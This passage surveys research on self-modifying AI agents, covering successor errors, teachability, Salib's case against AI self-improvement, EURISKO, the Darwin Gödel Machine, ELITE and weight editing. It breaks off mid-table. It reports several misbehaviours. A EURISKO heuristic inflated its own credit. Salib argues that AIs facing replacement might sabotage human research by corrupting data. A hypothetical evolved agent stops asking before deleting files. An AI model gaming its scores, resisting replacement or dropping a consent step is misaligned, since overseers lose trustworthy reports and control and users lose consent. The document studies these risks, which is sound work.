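An agent's mistakes about itself are among those that grow over time. In this model, an agent's beliefs are only about how the world will respond to its actions. If it is right about the world but wrong about how a successor will behave, it may choose an inferior successor, which counts as imperfect optimisation. An agent may therefore eventually lose everything because it misjudged a successor by a tiny amount in today's discounted value.

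A successor can also be nearly perfect and hide a disaster. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, the agent will receive either a common signal or a rare one, which has a probability of 0.001. After the common signal, the successor acts perfectly. After the rare one, it earns nothing ever again, which costs 9 units of value. The expected cost is 0.009, below the permitted 0.01, so the agent may install this successor. If it first tried the successor on a copy, 999 trials out of 1,000 would find nothing wrong. (The paper attaches the bad behaviour to the common signal, but the sums work only if it follows the rare one.)

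These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. If an outside check ensured that each new version was also within ε of the best, the loss would never exceed ε. A higher discount factor also delays the damage. At 0.99, an agent with an error of 0.01 takes 918 steps to lose all value, compared with 67 in the table. If people cared as little about the future as the discount factor implies, they would lose at most ε by their own standard. The growing loss matters when designers discount the future only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute.

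### Improvements that damage learning

An agent may correctly predict that a change will improve its performance but overlook its effect on the agent's ability to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. A Gödel machine also requires a proof, but one that covers the rest of the machine's lifetime.

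Their result depends on the *capacity* of the models that the agent can learn. They mostly measure it by VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a family of models can label yes or no in every possible way. For example, straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can divide three well-placed points into two groups in every possible way, but no arrangement of four points allows this.

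Ordinary learning theory guarantees that a learner given enough examples will probably come close to the best model in its family, whatever process produced the examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a single finite limit applies to the capacity of every model family that its changes could lead to.

Too much capacity is harmful because a model that can fit anything learns little from fitting the data. Suppose there are 200 equally common inputs, and the agent's models can fit any labels for them. The agent sees 100 of the inputs and fits them perfectly. It has still learned nothing about the other 100, and if their labels are arbitrary, it will get about half of them wrong. With more capacity, the same failure can happen with more examples, so if capacity can grow without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough.

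An agent can reach this state through a series of apparent improvements. Suppose its utility rises with how well it fits the current data and, slightly, with its capacity, and that it can always add a little capacity without worsening the fit. It can then always prove that the next addition raises its utility, so it never stops adding capacity.

As a safeguard, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a change only if it passes two checks:

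1. The new version's error on separate data is lower than the old version's by a set margin.
2. The new version's capacity is below a limit that depends on how much data the agent has.

With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a fixed amount, which limits how many changes the agent can make. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable is 10%, and each change must remove at least 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most 10 changes.

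These checks require little self-knowledge. The agent needs only an upper estimate of its capacity, which it can perhaps base on how many parameters it has without knowing what any of them do. But the estimate has to cover the whole agent, because a small change to its architecture and another to the way it represents data may each be within their own limits and together multiply its capacity.

The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because every real computer has finite memory, which always limits capacity. What matters is how capacity compares with the amount of data. Large neural networks also often generalise well with far more capacity than this theory recommends. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that a single network may do so, but argue that the risk accumulates when an agent expands its capacity over hundreds of changes. In their experiment, an agent that kept adding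 capacity ended with a loss of 0.409 on new data, compared with 0.350 for one that used the two checks. This shows that the first agent fitted its data too closely, but not that it could no longer learn.

The theorem concerns learning in general, but Wang and colleagues connect it to correction by people in a follow-up position paper from 2026. They call an agent *teachable* if it can still absorb corrections after any series of changes it is allowed to make. A very large model given 100 corrections may store each one as a special case and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. It would then pass tests that resemble the corrections and fail elsewhere. The agent may also have an incentive to become less teachable, because corrections can lower its score.

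An agent can also lose teachability by becoming simpler. Suppose it discards the internal features that represent consent because they don't improve its score. Later corrections about consent will look to it like unrelated exceptions. A limit on capacity would not prevent this, because the change reduces capacity. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that designers require every new version to keep a minimum responsiveness to correction, and reserve some trainable capacity that only corrections can use. They accept that this would reduce performance somewhat, and compare it to a driver keeping enough distance to brake.

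Research on ordinary neural networks offers some support for this concern, since these networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new data as training continues. However, they do not choose their own changes. A self-modifying agent could plausibly go further and select changes that make it less responsive, but this remains a hypothesis.

### Would an agent that knew its limits hold back?

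An agent that knew how badly it predicts the effects of its own changes might decide not to make them. Tětek and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open. In their model, this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be as error-prone as the rest of its reasoning.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) argues that AIs would hold back from improving themselves. People have reason to fear an AI more capable than they are, because its goals may conflict with theirs and it would be better at achieving its own. Salib argues that an AI considering whether to improve itself has the same reason to fear the improved version.

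Copying its goal into the new version may not let the AI avoid the danger, because it can easily copy only the function that its trainers used to reward it, and it may have learned to want something else. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so the program learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys that it had no use for. To preserve the goals it had actually learned, an AI would have to find them among billions of weights, and Salib expects this to be about as hard for the AI as it is for people. His argument therefore gives an AI that knows its self-knowledge is poor a reason to hold back from modifying itself.

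Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to do three things: improve itself, understand the risk of doing so, and *align* an improved version (make sure it keeps the original's goals).

| Order in which the capabilities arrive | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Risk, improvement, alignment, or risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result |
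| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align the result |
| Improvement, alignment, risk, or either order that starts with alignment | Improves as far as it can without stopping |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely become able to understand the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve itself, and then to align the improved system. To understand the risk, an AI only has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that knowledge and advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment should come last because an aligned system is only one of many kinds of capable system that the AI might build. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument about risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and none had solved alignment when Salib wrote.

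He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs are roughly as capable as people, if the AIs have a say. The prediction is about what AIs would choose, so progress driven by people does not refute it.

One weakness of the argument is that an AI could understand the general risk but fail to recognise it in a particular change. Creating a much more capable successor obviously calls for caution. A small edit to how the AI weighs feedback may look like routine maintenance, but it could change the AI's later goals just as much.

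### Aligned successors and competition

Salib accepts that an AI able to align its successors has no need to wait before improving itself. One way to align them would be to prove that they are safe, as a Gödel machine tries to do. He argues, however, that if AIs are likely to solve alignment before they can improve themselves, alignment must be easier than improving AI, which people can already do, so people should solve it soon too. But this assumes that AIs and people face the same problem. An AI might find alignment easier because it has to preserve goals it already has, while people also have to work out which goals to give it.

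*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view to Salib and argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. It accepts that present AIs do not understand their own weights, but says a later one might learn to edit them or design a new kind of AI that is much easier to understand. In Salib's terms, this AI would be on its way to solving alignment. It would then correct whatever it regards as a flaw, which may not be what people regard as a flaw. For example, an AI with a drive similar to human curiosity might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. The change would be safe by the AI's own standard but would remove something that people valued.

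If a cautious AI expects its rivals to improve themselves, it may still decide that waiting is more dangerous than creating a successor with slightly different goals. Salib sees the same pattern in American companies, which argue that if they stopped, their Chinese competitors would continue.

He thinks AIs could cooperate more easily. At first, very few would be able to improve themselves. They might show one another their code, or predict one another's choices because they are copies. If each would rather nobody improved, they would also have no reason to break an agreement as long as they trusted the others to keep it.

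The argument is weakest where it relies on AIs inspecting each other's code. An AI's goals are hard to find in its weights, which is why its own successor is a risk to it, and a rival that inspects those weights faces the same difficulty. Salib acknowledges that the other AI would have to understand the code. His argument about exact copies avoids this problem, but it doesn't help AIs trained by different companies.

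AI developers also usually stop running old models once they have better ones. Salib treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. But it could equally lead an AI to risk improving itself, since it would have little to lose. Either way, an AI that is cautious about its own goals is not necessarily safe for people.

### Does caution come naturally?

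Salib assumes that an AI capable of improving itself will see the danger. Commenters on the forum post *Another take on agent foundations* disagreed about this. The post argues that an AI that repeatedly improves itself must get new and complicated things right at the first attempt, with well-founded confidence. Extreme care is not enough, because careful reasoners still have blind spots. Suppose a plan has 20 parts, and the planner gives each a 99.9% chance of success. The planner would then expect the whole plan to succeed about 98% of the time. If the planner has overlooked problems that lower the chances of three parts to 80% each, the true figure is about 50%.

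One more optimistic commenter thought that most faults make a system somewhat worse without drastically changing its behaviour, so a competent AI would notice and undo them. The commenter cited OpenAI's video game bots, which did well even though a bug penalised them for reaching level 25. The commenter also thought that a general reasoner that understood how its parts fit together would realise that a change might affect its ability to fix problems, and would first try the change on a copy in a sandbox. Such caution does sometimes occur, as when a language model withdrew edits it had made to its own weights.

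A more sceptical commenter replied with the example of Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that sometimes disabled itself and had to be restarted by its programmer. The sceptic thought that reasoning correctly about self-modification might require a complicated theory, and that an AI could become able to modify itself before realising that it needed one. It might then make changes that each seem worth the risk, even though repeatedly accepting risks of that size leads to disaster. Another participant agreed about sufficiently complex changes, but was very unsure how complex they would have to be.

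The optimist asked whether the sceptic would trust themselves with a tool for modifying their own body and mind. The sceptic said they would probably use a dial that raised intelligence, despite the possible side effects, but not a tool for writing rules that rearrange cells, because the consequences would be too hard to foresee. The optimist answered that people in that position would leave the tool alone or do a lot of research first.

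That answer works when people can tell that they do not understand the tool. The sceptic's hardest case is an agent that wrongly thinks it understands a change, and so has no sense of ignorance to make it cautious. Suppose it believes that a change will affect its actions but not its values. It expects that if the change turns out badly, its later self will be disappointed and will reverse it. But the change also removes the disappointment, so the later self sees nothing to fix. A trial on a copy could still reveal the mistake if the unmodified original judges the result and tests how the copy reacts to its own bad behaviour. Asking the copy whether anything is wrong would not be enough, because it would sincerely answer no.

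## Programs that rewrite their own code and keep what scores well

EURISKO, the early program that sometimes disabled itself, tried changes to its own rules and kept the ones that seemed to work. It had no way to prove that a change was good, which a Gödel machine must do. Coding agents built on language models now improve themselves by similar trial and error, with better results. Both kinds of program can read the code they change, so they are a good test of how much a system needs to know about its parts beyond their text.

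### Rules stored in labelled pieces

In 1976, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning EURISKO, a program that worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalise it". The program stored each heuristic as a *unit*, a record divided into named fields called slots (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). Some slots contained tests for whether the heuristic applied, some contained the actions to take, and others recorded the unit's creator and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. At first every creator slot held Lenat's name, but the journalist George Johnson writes that more and more of them held the name of a heuristic as the program ran.

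Ordinary concepts were units too, and they could have two scores for worth. Lenat had EURISKO design fleets for a naval war game. The unit for energy guns started with a score of 500 as a weapon and 500 as part of the program. In simulated battles, ships could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, so the guns' worth as a weapon dropped to 100. EURISKO had also spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result, so the unit's worth as part of the program dropped to 400. This second score is a small piece of self-knowledge. It measures how useful a part has been, but not what the part does or what would go wrong without it.

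EURISKO compared the winning fleets with the losing ones and turned the differences into new design heuristics. Its fleets won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982, but Lenat had helped by going through the results every morning, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit. The designs were better suited to the game's rules than to a real war. One rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, which left enough crew after the first hit.

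### When heuristics rewrote heuristics

Heuristics were units like any others, so one heuristic could edit another. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so the rule about generalising successful operations applied to it. H12's quick preliminary test for whether it might be relevant required several conditions to hold together. EURISKO made a copy that required only one of them. The copy passed its preliminary test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than the original.

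EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalising the preliminary test at all. Most of these heuristics were likely to be too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded how well each one worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent. EURISKO had learned something about the consequences of editing itself from a bad edit that did no lasting harm.

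Two other heuristics were more dangerous. One, H59, quickly reached a worth of almost 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found such tricks very hard to prevent, because heuristics had full access to the code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

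According to the other heuristic, all heuristics written by EURISKO were terrible and should be eliminated. EURISKO had written this one too, and happened to eliminate it among the first. If the order had been different, the program could have lost most of what it had learned.

H59 had corrupted the record that EURISKO used to judge what worked, so more testing would not have exposed H59. EURISKO represented that record as just another slot, but Lenat knew that the whole selection process depended on it. He used that knowledge to decide what the program should not be able to change.

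### Why small edits made sense

Lenat's earlier program, AM, had found mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. For example, changing "set" to "list" in code that tests for a set of sets produces a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lenat came to see this success as luck. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a mathematical definition in Lisp often produces another mathematical definition.

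Heuristics did not have this advantage. At first, each had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and either could hold more than a page of code. Almost every change produced a rule that was useless or worse. Over six years, Lenat split these slots into dozens of specialised ones, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same crude edits then began to produce useful heuristics.

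The labels helped, as did the size. Any code in the slot *ThenDefineNewConcepts* creates new units, usually by copying an existing unit with some changes, and takes about ten seconds for each one. The label therefore gives an editing rule a good indication of what the code is for. Lenat contrasts this with changing a large, opaque block of Lisp, which almost never produced a meaningful change. He and John Seely Brown defended this view of the two programs in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), which stresses the advantage of a notation whose form mirrors its meaning.

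EURISKO's other results fit this explanation. Lenat had represented its main control loop as units so that the program could improve it, but the program's edits "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on its poor grasp of programming. EURISKO also tried replacing one of Lisp's tests for equality with a faster and stricter one throughout its code. A few replacements helped, but most caused bugs. It also found a way to overwrite basic data that Lisp relies on, which destroyed the environment it was running in. Lenat found this hard to stop once EURISKO could do it.

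In a separate experiment, Lenat simulated animals that competed and reproduced with mutations. Random mutation made almost no progress, but progress was rapid when heuristics guided the mutations, for instance by making an animal more alert to predators when it became worse at fighting.

A program that edits code can thus work with fairly little knowledge of its own if the code's structure contains the rest. Lenat supplied most of that structure, though EURISKO eventually defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

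### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have a much better grasp of programming than EURISKO had. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used one to build a coding agent that rewrites its own *scaffold*, the ordinary program code, prompts and tools around the model. The model's weights stay fixed. At the start, the scaffold has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

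1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few descendants have the best chance, but any agent may be picked.
2. A language model reads the record of how the parent performed, usually on a task it failed, and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
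5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents ran on models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and o3-mini for Polyglot. They had acquired tools for viewing specific lines and replacing specific pieces of text, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The improvements also worked with another model. When Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

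They also tested two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improvements in the agents never improved the editor. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. Both did worse than the full system, and the version without an archive barely improved. The archive allows rollback and also keeps agents that look like failures. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

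A failed edit does little harm here, because the parent still exists. This greatly weakens premise 4, that some damage can't be undone. But the protection depends on parts the agents cannot edit, including the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also identified one vital ability in advance, code editing, and made the system test every new agent for it.

Later systems change how the search works, and some make more of the search process editable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. In Koch's terms, the system can then change the mechanism that changes the rules,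 as well as the rules themselves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also revises its evaluation criteria during the search, though task results still guide it.

### Do the edits repair the failures behind them?

The scores could have risen because the agents diagnosed themselves well, or because a good filter selected from many mediocre edits. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (October 2026), Rong He found a way to distinguish these two explanations using the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs.

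When an edit begins with a failed task, the system draws that task at random from all the tasks the parent failed, which makes each such edit a small randomised experiment. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 5 of them. The task that prompted the edit has a 5 in 40 chance of being among those 5 if the edit had nothing to do with it, and the chance should be higher if the diagnosis mattered.

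Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The new agents solved 8.3% of those tasks and 11.6% of their parents' other failures, a difference well within the range of chance. If diagnosis had raised the repair rate by 8 percentage points, the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting it, so a large effect is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

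The edits could still have been useful and deliberate. The instructions asked for general improvements, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failed task. Early in one run, three different failures each led to a proposal to let the editing tool change a range of lines, which is sensible for almost any task. An edit that fixes a cause common to all the failures would also help the failed task that prompted it no more than the others.

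On average, though, the edits had little net effect. In the full system's SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. The best score can still rise, because the system keeps lucky edits in its archive and builds on them. To estimate how much luck alone could raise the best score, Rong He simulated the three SWE-bench runs with edits whose average effect was zero. For the runs with an archive, the simulated effects varied as much as those in the real logs.

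| Version | Best score in the real run | Typical best score in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% |

Keeping the edits that score well is therefore enough to explain these gains, even if the edits are useless on average. The simulation does not prove that this happened, particularly since its settings came from the same runs.

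It also leaves open why agents did better when they edited themselves than when the original agent edited them. Zhang and colleagues credit improvements that build on one another. There is no sign in the logs that better agents made better edits, but agents that edited themselves more often produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, they succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 33% for the original agent. The original agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the agents it edited became less like it. Perhaps the later agents had better editing tools. Rong He compares the effect to organisms that evolve to tolerate mutations. Neither explanation requires the agents to have understood themselves better.

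### Repairing one failure and causing others

In a second set of experiments, an editor that saw a failure directly did repair it. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions following a short page of instructions. Rong He then showed the model one question it had got wrong, with its response and the correct answer, and asked it to diagnose the mistake and revise the instructions without mentioning the question.

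Of 27 usable revisions, 14 corrected the answer to the question the model had seen, about twice the 7.6 expected by chance. But the revisions lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, and only 4 raised it. They made 31% of the previously right answers wrong.

More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space before answering or did not give the answer in the required format. One line of the instructions had kept answers short and told the model how to finish. Revisions that kept this line lost 4.9 points on average, and those that rewrote it lost 26. Scoring more leniently and allowing more space for answers halved the average loss. The line was vital but looked like a note about style, and the one bad answer the model was considering gave it no reason to keep the line.

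Sometimes the diagnosis was wrong. Rong He had added a harmful rule to some of the instructions. It told the model to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" when the correct answer was "5". In 12 cases, the model saw a failure that this rule had caused. In 6 of them, its diagnosis was that it had *failed to follow* the rule. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. The model's explanation was plausible but pointed to the wrong change, as it did for the insomniacs who blamed anxiety when a hot bedroom was keeping them awake.

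In a follow-up study, the model could not edit the line about answer format, and revisions broke only 5 to 7% of correct answers. The two studies also differed in other ways, so protecting that line may not account for the whole improvement.

The follow-up also tested how much it helps to know where a fault is. Qwen3-4B answered questions about a shop by writing short programs that used a library of helper functions, some of which contained planted bugs. When the model could rewrite the whole library after seeing a failure, its score on new questions rose by 4.4 points. When the experimenters restricted it to the part that needed changing, the score rose by 11.2 points, but the model had not found the bug itself. The restricted edits also broke about 5% of the correct answers, while the broader edits, which often changed nothing, broke almost none.

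Repeated testing can make up for some of this missing knowledge. In another experiment on written instructions, the model made eight revisions in a row, and the experimenters kept a revision only if it did not lower the score on a separate set of questions. With one planted fault to remove, the score rose by 14.5 points when the model rewrote everything and by 13.3 when it first chose one part to change. With no planted fault, neither method helped. Choosing a part carefully can improve a single edit, but in this experiment the advantage disappeared once the system could try several times and discard the failures. The comparison covered only one small model and one kind of fault.

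### Improvement without benchmark scores

Knowledge of the code and tests of its results can partly replace each other, so an agent that reads its code carefully might need far fewer tests. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., November 2026) describes a method called ELITE that uses no benchmark scores while the agent is changing itself.

In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then names seven specific weaknesses and a remedy for each. Seven copies of the agent each implement one remedy, with instructions to change "the smallest coherent set" of components needed to complete it. The agent compares the results, looking for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and rewrites the best compatible ones as a single new version.

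A fixed program checks that each copy compiles, loads its tools and stays within the files it may change. The combined version must also get through a few short trial conversations. If it fails, the old version remains.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same scaffold and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two Gödel machines selected agents by their results on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that appear in the table. None of the methods used the other two benchmarks during the search.

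| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts used to guide the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 |
| ELITE without the fixed checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 0 |

ELITE almost matched the other methods on the tasks they had trained on and scored higher on the other two benchmarks. It took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The samples are small. On Verified, ELITE's lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is four tasks out of 50, though each figure is an average of three runs. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on Pro but again had the best scores on the other two benchmarks.

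One change from the Qwen run shows how reading code can catch a fault. A copy of the agent had changed its editing tool to accept text that nearly matched. When Ren and colleagues asked this tool to replace a setting called timeout_s, which did not exist, it replaced a different one called timeout_ms. The combined version still accepted near matches, but only if they differed in spaces at the ends of lines. A benchmark might never have exposed the fault, because it appears only when an agent asks to replace text that does not exist.

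The agent does not need introspection to edit itself, because it reads its code as any other programmer could. That code is also unusually easy to edit, because it is a small program that people wrote to be readable.

The method's careful reading missed some harmful changes. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, two of the five accepted versions lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro, and the method could not detect this. Reading replaced hundreds of benchmark tests, but the method still needed fixed, basic checks that the agent worked. Without them, it produced agents worse than the one it started from.

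### Abilities that no test covers

The table also shows a weakness of selection by score. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost 27 points on the tasks that guided it and nothing on the other two benchmarks. Improvements can carry over, as in the original experiments, where an agent that had evolved on SWE-bench doubled its predecessor's score on Polyglot. But whether they do depends on what the tasks have in common, and the selection process has no information about that.

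Zhang and colleagues warn that the same process could amplify bad behaviour over many generations if the benchmark does not measure safety. Any system that selects for a score also rewards changes that raise the score without improving the work.

An agent may lose an ability without any such trick. Suppose a coding agent's scaffold makes it ask the user before it deletes files. No benchmark task includes a user who would object to a deletion, and asking takes time. An edit that removes this step will leave the score unchanged or improve it slightly, and the new agent will still pass the test of its ability to edit code. Its descendants will also delete files without asking, and later edits may come to depend on that.

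Someone could add a test for this, but only after realising that the ability matters. In every system described here, people supplied that knowledge for the few functions they recognised as vital. Lenat protected the code that assigned credit, Zhang and colleagues tested for the ability to edit, and Ren and colleagues wrote the fixed checks. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes giving agents an explicit self-model whose most important entries only outside services can write, but reports no working system. Someone would still have to decide what the entries should cover.

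An archive makes it possible to undo a loss, but only after something detects it. The ancestor that asked before deleting files would still be in the archive, but it would score slightly lower than its descendants and so be less likely to become a parent again.

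## What an outside editor must know to change a trained network

Coding agents improve themselves by editing programs that people wrote to be readable. A trained network's weights have no names or comments, and nobody chose them individually, because training adjusts them all together until the network's output improves. Researchers can still change a single fact or habit in a language model by editing some of its weights directly. The editor is a person or another model, and the edit doesn't rely on any knowledge the network has of itself.

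### How an editor finds a fact and rewrites it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector called the *hidden state*, and every layer adds something to that vector. One part of a layer, the MLP, multiplies a list of neuron activations h by a matrix W and adds the result, Wh, to the hidden state.

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, localised facts by a method called causal tracing:

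1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all its hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, restoring a different saved hidden state each time, and record how far the right answer recovers.

The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues treated the matrix W in such a layer as a store that turns a key k, the activations for the Space Needle, into a value, the information about it. Their editing method, ROME, replaces the value with a new one, v*. In simplified form:

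W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The added matrix has *rank one*, meaning it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. It adds the vector v* − Wk to the output in proportion to how much the current activations overlap with k.

Suppose k is (1, 0), W turns it into (2, 0), and the editor wants (2, 3). The edit adds (0, 3) to the output whenever k occurs. An activation of (0, 1) does not overlap with k, so its output stays the same. But an activation of (0.6, 0.8), perhaps for another tower in Seattle, overlaps with k by 0.6, so its output shifts by (0, 1.8). The full version of ROME reduces such side effects by using statistics about the activations that ordinary text produces.

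### Where a fact seems to be and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that using causal tracing to locate where a model stores a fact did not usefully guide the choice of which layer to edit when replacing that fact with another. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. For one variant of the task, tracing results helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but the choice of layer predicted this far better.

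Researchers had often supported a claim about where a network stores a fact by editing that location and observing the expected change. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary for the change, or the best one to edit. A later layer can override what an earlier layer added to the hidden state, so editing the later layer can change the output without changing the earlier one.

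### Damage from one weight and from many edits

Removing a single weight can disable some networks. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues removed one weight from Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. The researchers could find this "super weight" by running the model once and looking for an extreme spike in its activations.

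An editor who changed 131,072 of the 7 billion weights at random would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including the one that does serious harm when changed. Experiments like those of Ling and colleagues, in which most random edits do little harm, therefore cannot show that a network has no such weight.

The danger may depend on the network's design. A super weight creates one enormous activation, which later layers carry along. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by Zihan Qiu and colleagues, found that a small addition to each attention layer (the part that moves information between tokens) greatly reduces such activations. Networks with this addition may not have super weights, but an editor would still have to check.

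Edits that are harmless alone can also damage a model when they accumulate. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied edits to the same model one after another. At first the model gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly.

In the same year, Wanli Yang and colleagues found that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse. They traced this to the software, which used two slightly different versions of the key in the formula. For some facts, this brought the divisor close to zero and made the change enormous. Using one version consistently prevented the collapse, so the collapses were partly a fault in the tool and not evidence that networks are fragile.

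AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, slows the gradual damage by choosing a row vector that has almost no overlap with activations the editor wants to protect. In the example above, replacing the row vector (1, 0) with (1, −0.75) gives the same new value for k and leaves the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, but it shifts the output for (0, 1) by (0, −2.25). In two dimensions, no row vector can change the value for k and protect both outputs. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, but each protected fact can reduce the number of directions available for edits, and the editor has to know what needs protection.

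Another solution is to leave the weights alone. Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, puts new facts in a separate layer on top of the network. After 10,000 consecutive edits, the model answered 99.9% of questions about the edited facts, and its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, changed by only 0.003%. Conventional training on the same facts taught it at most 36.3% of them and pushed perplexity above 1,000. Removing the separate layer easily undoes the edits, but about 2% of the answers to unrelated questions changed while it was in place.

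### A large model repairs a small one

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT used a language model as the outside editor. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra could inspect and change the weights in Python, and could run the small model 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or texts. It could not use gradients, the calculations a training program uses to adjust each weight.

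Qwen3.5-0.8B has a known fault called looping. When it reasons at length before answering, it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of space. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Astra's prompt named looping as a possible problem but did not suggest a solution.

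Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained a productive piece of reasoning and a version of it that went in circles.
2. It ran the texts through the small model and averaged the hidden states at one layer, separately for the two kinds of text. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the *loop direction*, u.
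3. It edited the MLP matrices in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of such a matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the hidden state when it is active. Astra replaced w with w − α(u·w)u, where α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose u is (1, 0) and a column is (0.5, 2). With α = 1 the column becomes (0, 2), which no longer pushes the hidden state towards looping. With α = 6 it becomes (−2.5, 2), which pushes the hidden state away from looping five times as hard as the original column pushed it towards looping. Like a ROME edit, this is a rank-one change to the matrix.

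Astra chose the columns and the strength by trial and error on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
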